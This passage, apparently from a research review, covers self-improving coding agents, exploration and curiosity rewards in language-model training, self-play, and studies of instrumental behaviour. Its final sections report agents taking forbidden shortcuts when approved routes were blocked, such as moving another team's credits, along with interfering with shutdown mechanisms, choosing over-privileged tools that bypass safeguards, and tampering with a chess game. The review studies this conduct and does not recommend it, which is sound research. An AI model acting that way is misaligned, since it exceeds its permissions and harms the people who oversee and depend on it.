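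With the fixed improver, agents got better at programming, but the improved agents never made the next change. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, mostly in the early rounds. The full system gained 30, so recursion seems to have added the other 11. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent with the fixed improver, which suggests that the improved agents were better at modifying themselves.

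### Other ways to choose a parent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used the greedy rule from the start. Their system keeps an archive, but only so that the agent can read about earlier attempts. The best agent so far always makes the next change, where "best" means having the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

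with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds per task. An agent that runs out of time loses half its value. The formula therefore rewards efficiency directly, so if the agent becomes faster or cheaper, we don't need Omohundro's argument to explain why.

In one run of 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The score reached 47 per cent in round 9, fell to 27 per cent in round 13 and reached 53 per cent in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance alone could easily move a score by 7 points, but the fall to 27 per cent was probably a real setback. It did little lasting harm because the search could go back to a better agent.

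This result looks as good as the Darwin Gödel Machine's and took far fewer rounds, but Robeyns and colleagues used different tasks and started with a more sophisticated agent. Their agent could delegate work to other agents and had an overseer that stepped in when it got stuck. The greedy run from Zhang's team is a fairer comparison because it differs from the full Darwin Gödel Machine mainly in how it chooses parents.

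Robeyns and colleagues found that their agent improved little on difficult mathematics and science questions. O3-mini, the reasoning model inside the agent, scored 87 per cent on the mathematics and 79 per cent on the science by itself, while the starting agent averaged 76 per cent across both. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. The researchers suspect that some of the agent's additions interrupted reasoning that was already good. When a model already does a task well alone, improving the code around it may not help much.

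Both search rules assume that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) disputes this, reporting that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. Its method instead rates an agent by the combined scores of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45 per cent of tasks but its descendants average 40, while agent B solves 35 per cent and its descendants average 50. A greedy search would branch from A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. The system has to estimate the descendants' scores as it runs (The Decoder, *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*). It outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot with less computing time.

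Stanley and Lehman argued that a search for an ambitious goal should reward novelty, since early scores mislead. The Huxley-Gödel Machine offers another way to find stepping stones. It still uses only scores, but it judges a version by the scores of its descendants. An agent with a fixed goal could likewise value an unpromising version for what its descendants achieve, without being curious. The method needs some descendants to judge by, so it is little help with a version that has none yet.

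### Letting the improver change itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot alter the step that proposes improvements, which its designers wrote for programming. *Hyperagents* describes a system without this restriction. Each agent contains a part that does the task and a part that makes improvements, and the improving part can rewrite both. The improving part starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It also has access to earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds left.

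The researchers tested it on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to learn to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. They ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on the final test, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

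| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

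In the paper-review task, much of the rise from 0 to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. The starting agent scored zero because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its answers. Once an agent fixes the format, it can get about half the answers right without any judgement. One agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right 49 per cent of the time. For comparison, a reviewing program designed by people scored 0.630.

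The format also makes the ablations harder to interpret. A median of zero means that at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that scored zero. The upper end of the interval, 0.560, suggests that at least one run without an archive got past the format problem. The comparison therefore mostly measures how often each version got past that problem, and is weaker evidence of how far it could have improved afterwards.

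The robot results are harder to interpret because they depended partly on the paper reviews, even though the starting agent already scored a little above zero with robots. An agent that failed a short preliminary test on either job received zero for all the remaining tasks on both, so one that wrote excellent robot rewards but gave its paper reviews in the wrong format would get little credit. The full system's interval doesn't overlap with either ablation's, so the archive and the editable improver probably helped, but we can't say how much they would help with robots alone.

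Making the fixed step editable brought no clear benefit in programming, where that step already suited the work. The hyperagent system's score on the 50 Polyglot tasks rose from 14 to 34 per cent, close to the original system's 38 per cent.

### Whether improvement skills transfer

To test whether the improver itself had got better, the researchers gave it a task it had never seen, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They measured the result with improvement@50, or imp@50. They kept the improver unchanged, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, chose the one that scored best on a separate set of problems, and subtracted the starting agent's test score from the chosen agent's.

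The original improver had a median imp@50 of 0.0 (interval 0.0 to 0.130), while hyperagents from the earlier runs on papers and robots reached 0.630 (interval 0.540 to 0.630). Transferring only the improver gave 0.620, and transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the improver.

This is some of the best evidence so far for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, because the system changed its own procedure for making changes, and the new procedure worked better on a different problem. The improvers wrote programs to track their scores across rounds and, without being told to, kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, an improver recorded that a change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and proposed combining the strictness of one earlier version with the balance of another.

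The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.630 reflects skill at noticing and fixing that problem. A longer experiment suggests that the transferred skills were mainly a head start. When the researchers ran the full system for 200 rounds, letting the improver continue to change, it reached 0.640 starting from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 starting from the original agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Hyperagents* also reports that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks never change.

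### Exploration in the service of a score

In another experiment, the researchers let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule began as random choice. In all five runs, within a few rounds, agents replaced it with one that added an exploration bonus of the form

c × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of children an agent has, N is the total number of children, and c sets the size of the bonus. An agent with no children gets about three times the bonus of an agent with nine. Later versions also gave credit for diversity, and some explored more when progress slowed.

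| Rule for choosing parents | Average test score on the two jobs |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Rewritten by the agents | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Designed by people | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

The differences are not statistically significant. Random choice did surprisingly well, given that the starting agent scored 0.030. This is another sign that keeping old versions matters more than the exact rule for choosing among them.

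Some hyperagents also planned around the number of rounds left, making ambitious changes early and small refinements later. This resembles the agent with two levers, which explores only if it has enough pulls left.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a system that designs optimisation algorithms. One agent edits the algorithm, while a "hyper agent" edits both that agent's instructions and its own. When new designs scored worse than an earlier one, the hyper agent forbade minor edits, tried to define what would count as a really new design, and wrote principles for inventing new algorithms into its own instructions. The best score during the search eventually rose from 0.920 to 0.971, where 1 is perfect.

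The hyper agent demanded novelty when the score stalled, whereas a curious agent might have kept looking for new designs even while the old ones were improving steadily. This fits the view that an agent will seek variety as a means to an ordinary goal. It is weaker evidence that the agent worked this out for itself, because the exploration bonus is a standard formula that the language model had very likely seen in training, and Yu and colleagues had given the hyper agent the job of making the search open-ended.

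The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors are good evidence that varied search helps, but they give little reason to think that any agent in the system must value novelty for its own sake. The designers did build something like curiosity into the search by preserving weaker agents and favouring neglected ones, though both features can be justified purely as ways to raise the score. To test whether valuing novelty matters, researchers would have to add a reward for it while keeping the archive, and see whether the agents improved for longer.

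### Lessons that make an agent worse

Self-improvement can also fail even when the system saves everything it learns. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that browse the web and write notes for themselves after each task. These agents don't rewrite their code, but like programs that do, they must decide which lessons to keep.

Ye and colleagues ran two such methods three times each on groups of web tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the results varied more from run to run than those of an agent without notes. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points. Luck early in a run changes the notes, which change how the agent handles the next task, and the difference can grow. This is a good reason to be cautious about the coding-agent results that come from single runs.

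The order of the tasks mattered too. With the tasks in their usual order, one method raised the average success rate by 1.5 points, which could have been chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The usual order ran roughly from easy to hard, so it served as an unintended curriculum.

Some of the agents' notes were wrong. For example, they recommended using programming interfaces when the agents could only use a browser. Clearer information about the environment and the tasks recovered 31 per cent of the lost performance. These agents lacked a reliable way to check their conclusions, and a curious agent without one could write the same bad notes.

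The methods also helped less than they had with older models. One had raised an earlier agent's success rate on a large set of web tasks from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent, but the newer agent reached 55.3 per cent on those tasks without any notes. The gains on mathematics and science questions were also small. But newer models don't always benefit less, since the best SWE-bench agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine improved more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older model used during its evolution.

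### Who decides how to learn

Liu and van der Schaar object to learning loops that people have fixed in advance. They say agents need metacognition instead, which they divide into knowing what one can and can't do, planning what to learn and how, and judging whether the learning worked. An athlete taking up a new sport does all three, for example by noticing that practising alone no longer helps and looking for a coach.

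They expect fixed methods to fail when the subject or the agent changes. A method that works for reasoning problems may be useless for learning to move a robot's hand. A change in the agent can also cause failure. For instance, if its ability to produce answers improves faster than its ability to check them, a method that relies on the agent's own checking will stop working.

The hyperagent experiments support the first prediction. With its fixed step, which was written for programming, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both new jobs. After people rewrote that step by hand, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the editable version's lead over it was not statistically significant. So the agents' ability to revise their own method saved the designers some work, but these results don't show that it took the agents further than good human design could.

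Liu and van der Schaar also point to Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, chooses its own next tasks and saves the skills it learns as code. It did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by an expert, although people had still determined how it learned each skill. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that such comparisons are preliminary and that their hypothesis needs systematic study.

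Their argument is also compatible with any goal. They count metacognition as the agent's own if the agent makes the decisions while it learns, even if people programmed it to do so. An agent could plan and judge its own learning to raise a score that somebody else chose. They also don't want the agent to have complete control, because it might get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from what people value.

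None of these experiments tests whether an agent would decide on its own to improve itself, because the agents are instructed to do so. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each parent agent a change to make, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent is instructed to find an improvement and implement it.

The test proposed above for a chess program would also work for a coding agent. Researchers could give the agent ordinary programming tasks and permission to edit its own code, then see whether it builds a better editing tool when it has 500 similar tasks to do but not when it has only one. An agent that built the tool in both cases might be curious, or might just have learned the habit in training.

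## Training language models with and without self-set tasks

Training changes a language model itself, whereas the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the code around one. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models for mathematics and programming, and this method rewards little besides correct answers. That makes it a good test of whether an extrinsic reward alone can keep expanding what a model can do.

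For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program checks them. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A common algorithm gives each answer the weight

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. The reward then teaches the model nothing about that problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, although the problems it always fails are the ones it most needs to learn from.

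Training also makes a model's answers more alike, because it keeps strengthening whatever worked. This helps when the usual approach is right, but the model may stop producing a rare approach that would have solved another problem.

### Sharper or more capable?

Researchers look for this loss with a test called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

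pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves problem A on 20 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate has risen from 11 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained models did better than their base models on one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose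 from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

A base model might get some of these answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest questions it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a guessed program would almost never pass all of its tests.

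The loss of variety explains only part of the gap. When the researchers made a trained model's answers as random as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while imitation can teach it new ones.

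However, making a rare success reliable can matter a great deal in a long task. If a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time, it completes the proof about once in ten million attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it completes it about once in three. The model could already do each step some of the time, but only the improved model can complete the proof in practice. Pass@k on short problems would not detect this gain.

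### Longer training and help with hard problems

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) cites findings by other researchers that training can widen the set of problems a model solves if it goes on for long enough, or that models learn new skills by combining old ones. The paper's own results modestly support the finding about longer training. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 73.8 per cent of problems within 64 attempts before training, 74.6 per cent after an ordinary run and 76.2 per cent after a run four times as long. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, since a base model may need more than 64 attempts to overtake a trained one. The starting model had also learned from larger models trained by reinforcement learning, so it wasn't a base model in the same sense.

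Cai and colleagues addressed the problem of all-failed groups. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the model learned from these before the usual training. They repeated the process three times, moving to harder problems as the model improved. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

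This shows that reinforcement learning can be part of a process that adds ability. It is weaker evidence that reward alone adds ability, because the teacher supplied solutions the model had not found, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model adds ability. Still, 20 solutions per round is very little teaching for a gain this large.

By late 2026, the dispute was largely about what has to be added to ordinary training. Cai and colleagues and Punjwani and Goldblum both start from the problem that a reward can strengthen only what the model already produces. Cai and colleagues add a teacher, while Punjwani and Goldblum add a search for novelty. These experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, so they don't show how far the reward alone would take a much larger model trained for much longer.

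### Rewards for unfamiliar answers

If a model needs to produce new solutions before training can strengthen them, a curiosity bonus might help. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, gave a model extra reward for answers that it considered improbable. For an answer of T tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T),

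where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus of about 0.11. If the probabilities were 0.5, the bonus is about 0.69.

A model could exploit this by writing improbable nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward:

new reward = r + w × min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here κ sets the limit, α scales the bonus, and w shrinks during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 4, and α and w are both 1. The two bonuses then change the rewards as follows:

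| Answer | Token probability 0.9 | Token probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.75 |

Unfamiliar correct answers earn the most and confident mistakes lose the most, but a wrong answer never earns more than a right one.

With the bonus, a model averaged 50.6 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2 after the same training without it. On a benchmark from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the bonus raised pass@16 from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent, a difference of about two problems, since the examination has only 30. When the researchers kept w constant instead of shrinking it, the average across the four benchmarks was 48.2, the same as without the bonus.

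Punjwani and Goldblum got a less encouraging result when they added a novelty bonus directly to the reward. They adapted the random-network bonus that had worked in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using the language model's internal activity to measure how unfamiliar an answer was, and gave the bonus only for correct answers. The bonus still slightly lowered the model's mathematics scores. After training, the model also did worse on a set of general tests than the starting model. The reward covered only mathematics, so it did not correct damage to the model's other knowledge.

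They then gave the search for novelty to a separate copy of the model, the explorer. After training the explorer with the bonus, they kept the shortest correct solution it had found to each problem, up to 500 in all. A second copy, the student, learned from these solutions and then trained on correctness alone. The explorer and the student together used as many training steps as one ordinary run. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks:

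| Training | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Correctness only | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Correctness plus novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

The gain at 64 attempts suggests that the student could solve more problems and wasn't just more reliable on familiar ones. But the student's training differed from the ordinary run in three ways: the explorer's bonus, a stage of imitation, and a filter that favoured short solutions. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from novelty.

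The disagreement over direct novelty bonuses may be smaller than it looks. Dai and colleagues found a benefit only when the bonus shrank over time. Punjwani and Goldblum found one when the student never received the bonus, and that student benefited most from the search in these experiments. In both cases, the final stage of training focused on correct answers. Novelty seems useful for finding solutions, but continuing to reward it may make a model worse at everything else.

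### A model that writes its own problems

When a model is rewarded for unfamiliar answers, people still choose the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote its own problems. As proposer, it wrote a short Python program and an input, and Python ran the program to find the output. As solver, the same model saw part of this and had to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checked the answer. The process began with a single program that returned its input.

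The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts on which the solver succeeds:

- if s is 0 or 1, the proposer earns 0;
- otherwise, it earns 1 − s.

Suppose the solver attempts each of three problems eight times. It never solves the first, so the proposer earns nothing for it. It solves the second once, which earns the proposer 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and the third six times, which earns 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The proposer therefore earns the most from a problem the solver can only just solve, rather than one it solves half the time.

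A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, already specialised in code, improved its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. Several models trained on human-selected mathematics problems still did better at mathematics.

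Experiments on a general-purpose version of the model show how much the proposer's reward mattered:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8% |
| Full system | 46.8% |
| Proposer receives no training | 45.4% |
| Proposer doesn't see earlier problems | 43.8% |

Without the reward for suitably difficult problems, the system kept 5.6 of its 7 points of improvement. It lost more when the researchers removed both the examples of the proposer's earlier problems and the instruction to write something different. So variety seems to have mattered more than the reward for difficulty, and much of that variety came from the researchers' instruction.

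### When self-set problems stop helping

Zhao and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on tests similar to its training problems, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving after 200 steps. Later work on similar systems gives less reason to expect gains to continue over long runs. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes rapid early gains followed by instability or collapse, as the proposer drifts towards problems that are trivial or unsolvable. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that in one such system, R-Zero, the proposer stagnates early, at about the time the solver stops improving.

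Problems that look new can also exercise the same skills as old ones. A proposer might change the story in a word problem from apples to trains while the solver practises the same algebra. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes many of the gains that fade to this kind of repetition, which methods miss when they compare only the wording of problems. These methods may also compare problems only within the current batch, which lets the proposer return to old ones later. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned what it can from its problems, further training just makes it imitate itself.

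In the most detailed study of the plateau, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second copy invented practice theorems and was rewarded more for those that the first copy found hard but could sometimes prove. With only this reward to guide it, the second copy produced plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but practising on them was no better than ordinary training on the original theorems.

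The inventor did better when it had to write an easier theorem related to one the solver had failed to prove. But it began to write long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or", which were hard enough to earn the reward but taught the solver little. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy of the model, the guide, which scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. They fitted curves to the results to estimate the share of theorems each method would eventually prove. The estimate was 65.5 per cent without the guide and 67.1 per cent with it, the latter being 7 per cent higher than the estimate for ordinary training. The guide's benefit is fairly uncertain, since the estimates could shift by about one percentage point depending on which results the researchers used.

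Ordinary training left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million attempts. With practice theorems and the guide, the model proved almost 10 per cent of them in 8 million attempts. Part of that gain may come from the extra attempts, but the model was making progress on these theorems from the start. This result is a reply to Yue and colleagues that doesn't depend on a teacher's solutions. An easier theorem gives the solver a chance to earn a reward, and what it learns may help it prove the harder one. The practice theorems are stepping stones in Stanley and Lehman's sense, but the system needed a list of human-chosen objectives to find useful ones.

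The researchers also helped by reading the practice theorems during a long test run, looking for flaws and rewriting the guide's instructions to penalise them. The guide did not learn during training. Bailey and colleagues expect that it would need to learn for the hardest problems, because what makes a practice theorem a good stepping stone will change.

Loss of variety can also stop the process. With a different training algorithm, the solver's answers became so uniform that it proved a given theorem on nearly every attempt or on almost none. The inventor got no reward in either case, so it had no signal to learn from.

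Chen and colleagues describe a study which concluded that self-play collapses unless something controls which problems enter training and something outside the model anchors the reward. Absolute Zero uses Python to anchor the reward. R-Zero has no outside check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so a mistake that the solver makes consistently can earn a reward.

### Is a reward for learnable problems curiosity?

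The proposer's reward in Zhao and colleagues' system measures how often the solver fails. They intend it to measure how much the model could learn from a problem, an aim similar to that of the rewards for learning progress in earlier work on curiosity. How often the solver fails can differ from how much it learns, since the long "or" theorems kept earning a similar reward without teaching much. To reward learning itself, the system would have to test the solver before and after it practised.

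A reward written to raise test scores could still produce curiosity, because selection for one outcome can produce agents that value another, as it did in Singh and colleagues' simulations. A model trained to propose learnable problems might come to value learning, or it might propose good problems only when instructed. The Absolute Zero results can't distinguish these cases because the outer loop prompts the model for new problems at every step.

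A useful test would compare the two versions of the model, with and without a trained proposer, on an unrelated job. If only the version with the trained proposer preferred the more informative of two equally useful actions, that would be some evidence that its training had produced more than skill at proposing tasks.

Amayuelas and colleagues set out conditions that a curious language-model agent should meet:

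1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve while it is acting, because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for the improvement it expects from them.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left its context, the text it can currently see.
5. If its work is open-ended, it chooses for itself what to investigate.

Repeated sampling does not meet these conditions. When a model makes 256 separate attempts at a problem, the last attempt uses no more knowledge than the first. A wider range of attempts may well find an answer, but the model does not choose any of them for what it might learn. Dai and colleagues' bonus does not meet the first condition, because it measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own words, so an odd phrasing of a familiar proof could earn it.

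Absolute Zero does better. A model that predicts a program's output is predicting how its environment will respond, and training stores the improvement in its weights. The proposer also earns more reward for problems the solver might learn from, although the model can choose only among Python puzzles. The second condition is the main obstacle. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning changes a model between episodes, so the model can't use what it has just observed to decide what to do next. Their argument depends on what counts as an episode. If the whole training run is one episode, the model does learn during it, but stops learning when training ends.

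A language model can also improve its predictions through in-context learning, which uses earlier observations in its context and leaves its weights unchanged. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether in-context learning could supply a curiosity reward with little compute. They used one fixed model to make predictions and trained a second to choose actions. They compared how well the first model predicted later events with and without an observation in its context, and rewarded the second model if the observation helped.

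But an observation can improve predictions even when it adds no general knowledge. If a robot sees that it is beside a door, it can better predict what it will see next, even if it already knows exactly how doors and rooms work. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions equals the true information gain in every environment where the present state affects what happens next.

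They also prove a positive result for settings in which an action's outcome doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses which of several independent samples to test. Over a long enough series of tests, their reward approaches the true information gain, and agents trained with it explored well in controlled experiments. A coding agent faces the harder case, because each edit changes what its next command will do.

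An approximate reward may still be useful. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them as it acts, and chooses its actions without a reward for any task. They judge that it meets the first four conditions. It did not meet the fifth, because people had specified what kinds of hypotheses it could consider. WorldLLM worked best when it sought out its own prediction errors, and less well with a reward for learning progress, which was hard to estimate.

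## Language-model agents given a narrow task

Most of the language models described so far improved because researchers put them through a training loop or told them to change their own code. To test whether any goal leads to self-improvement, researchers can give an agent an ordinary job, say nothing about gaining resources or abilities, and see whether it tries to gain more of either than the job requires.

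It is easy to read too much into what such an agent does. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns that research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals risks repeating the mistakes of ape-language research in the 1970s. Many researchers then believed that apes had learned sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped so too, until he studied recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. The paper recommends proper control conditions for the AI research. For example, some AI agents tampered with a chess game to beat a stronger opponent, but especially when researchers had told them that they could not win by normal play.

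### Shortcuts at work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used such controls. They gave ten models seven jobs that a company might give a remote assistant, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or saving an experiment before a machine shuts down. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's resources or interfering with a mechanism that would stop the work. The instructions didn't mention the shortcut, but the agent could find it by looking around. A program checked the state of the files and services, so the results didn't depend on what the agent reported.

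Each model did every job three times under eight conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Converting the reported differences between conditions into numbers of runs gives:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
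| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

The best evidence about motive comes from the two conditions that permitted a shortcut. The agents took it 17 times when it helped with the job and only once when it didn't. They seem to have wanted extra resources or control only as a means of doing the job, because an agent that valued them for their own sake would have taken them either way.

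This does not establish the instrumental convergence thesis, however. Using a permitted shortcut that helps with the job is ordinary good sense, and the thesis also says that agents with very different goals will tend to use the same means. The seven jobs provide some variety, but three of them account for 73 of the 86 cases.

Blocking the approved route had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, from 4 runs to 37, even though the rules still forbade them. An audit of the 86 cases, with most of the labeling done by language models, found a real shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved route first, and in 78 it explained the shortcut by referring to the job. In one job with a blocked route, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits to cover a shortfall and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 instead reported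 the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

GPT-5.5's choice was the more common one. Even with the approved route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five. An agent whose only goal was to finish the job would have taken it whenever it could. Most of these agents behaved more like Thorstad's would-be bank robber, who has a use for the money but also cares about the law.

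Raising the stakes made no difference. But when the approved route was open, the agents finished the job in 98.9 per cent of runs, so the shortcut could hardly improve their success rate.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. All ten models had the same jobs, so having a goal can't explain the difference. Their training is the more likely cause. The behaviour was fairly easy to change. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the jobs with the Gemini models and blocked the approved route, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the agents of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the job was stuck.

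A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 runs, though a model could be suspicious without writing it down. They also cite a study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, who found little scheming in realistic settings, though the rate changed a lot when the prompt included short passages encouraging the model to act independently.

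### More authority than the job needs

Agents overreach more often when no rule forbids it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, such as updating an employee's manager in a company's records. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job alone. Three worked through normal channels, while the other three had broader access or bypassed safeguards. They counted how often an agent used one of these more powerful tools before trying all three ordinary ones.

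Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks, and the small model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

Much of this resulted from tool errors. Each ordinary tool returned an error, such as a lost connection, the first time an agent called it, while the powerful tools always worked. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but switched to one after a single failure in 13 tasks and after two failures in 35. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task has some reason to switch, because a tool that has just failed looks less reliable than one it hasn't tried. As with the blocked route, the agents turned to more powerful options when their usual ones stopped working.

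*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling each tool in the same tasks with its level of access and a "privilege cost" from 1 to 10 reduced overreach by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels of the same format that gave a tool's response time did not reduce it. If agents wanted authority, telling them which tools had the most should have made those tools more attractive.

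So at least some of the overreach happened because agents gave too little attention to authority, which the labels corrected. But the word "cost" may have suggested that agents should avoid high numbers. For most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use as little authority as possible worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks that an agent finished without any powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent.

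### Instrumental answers during training

These experiments tested finished models, so they can't show whether training on narrow tasks makes a model more inclined to use instrumental strategies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. The developers trained it first on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

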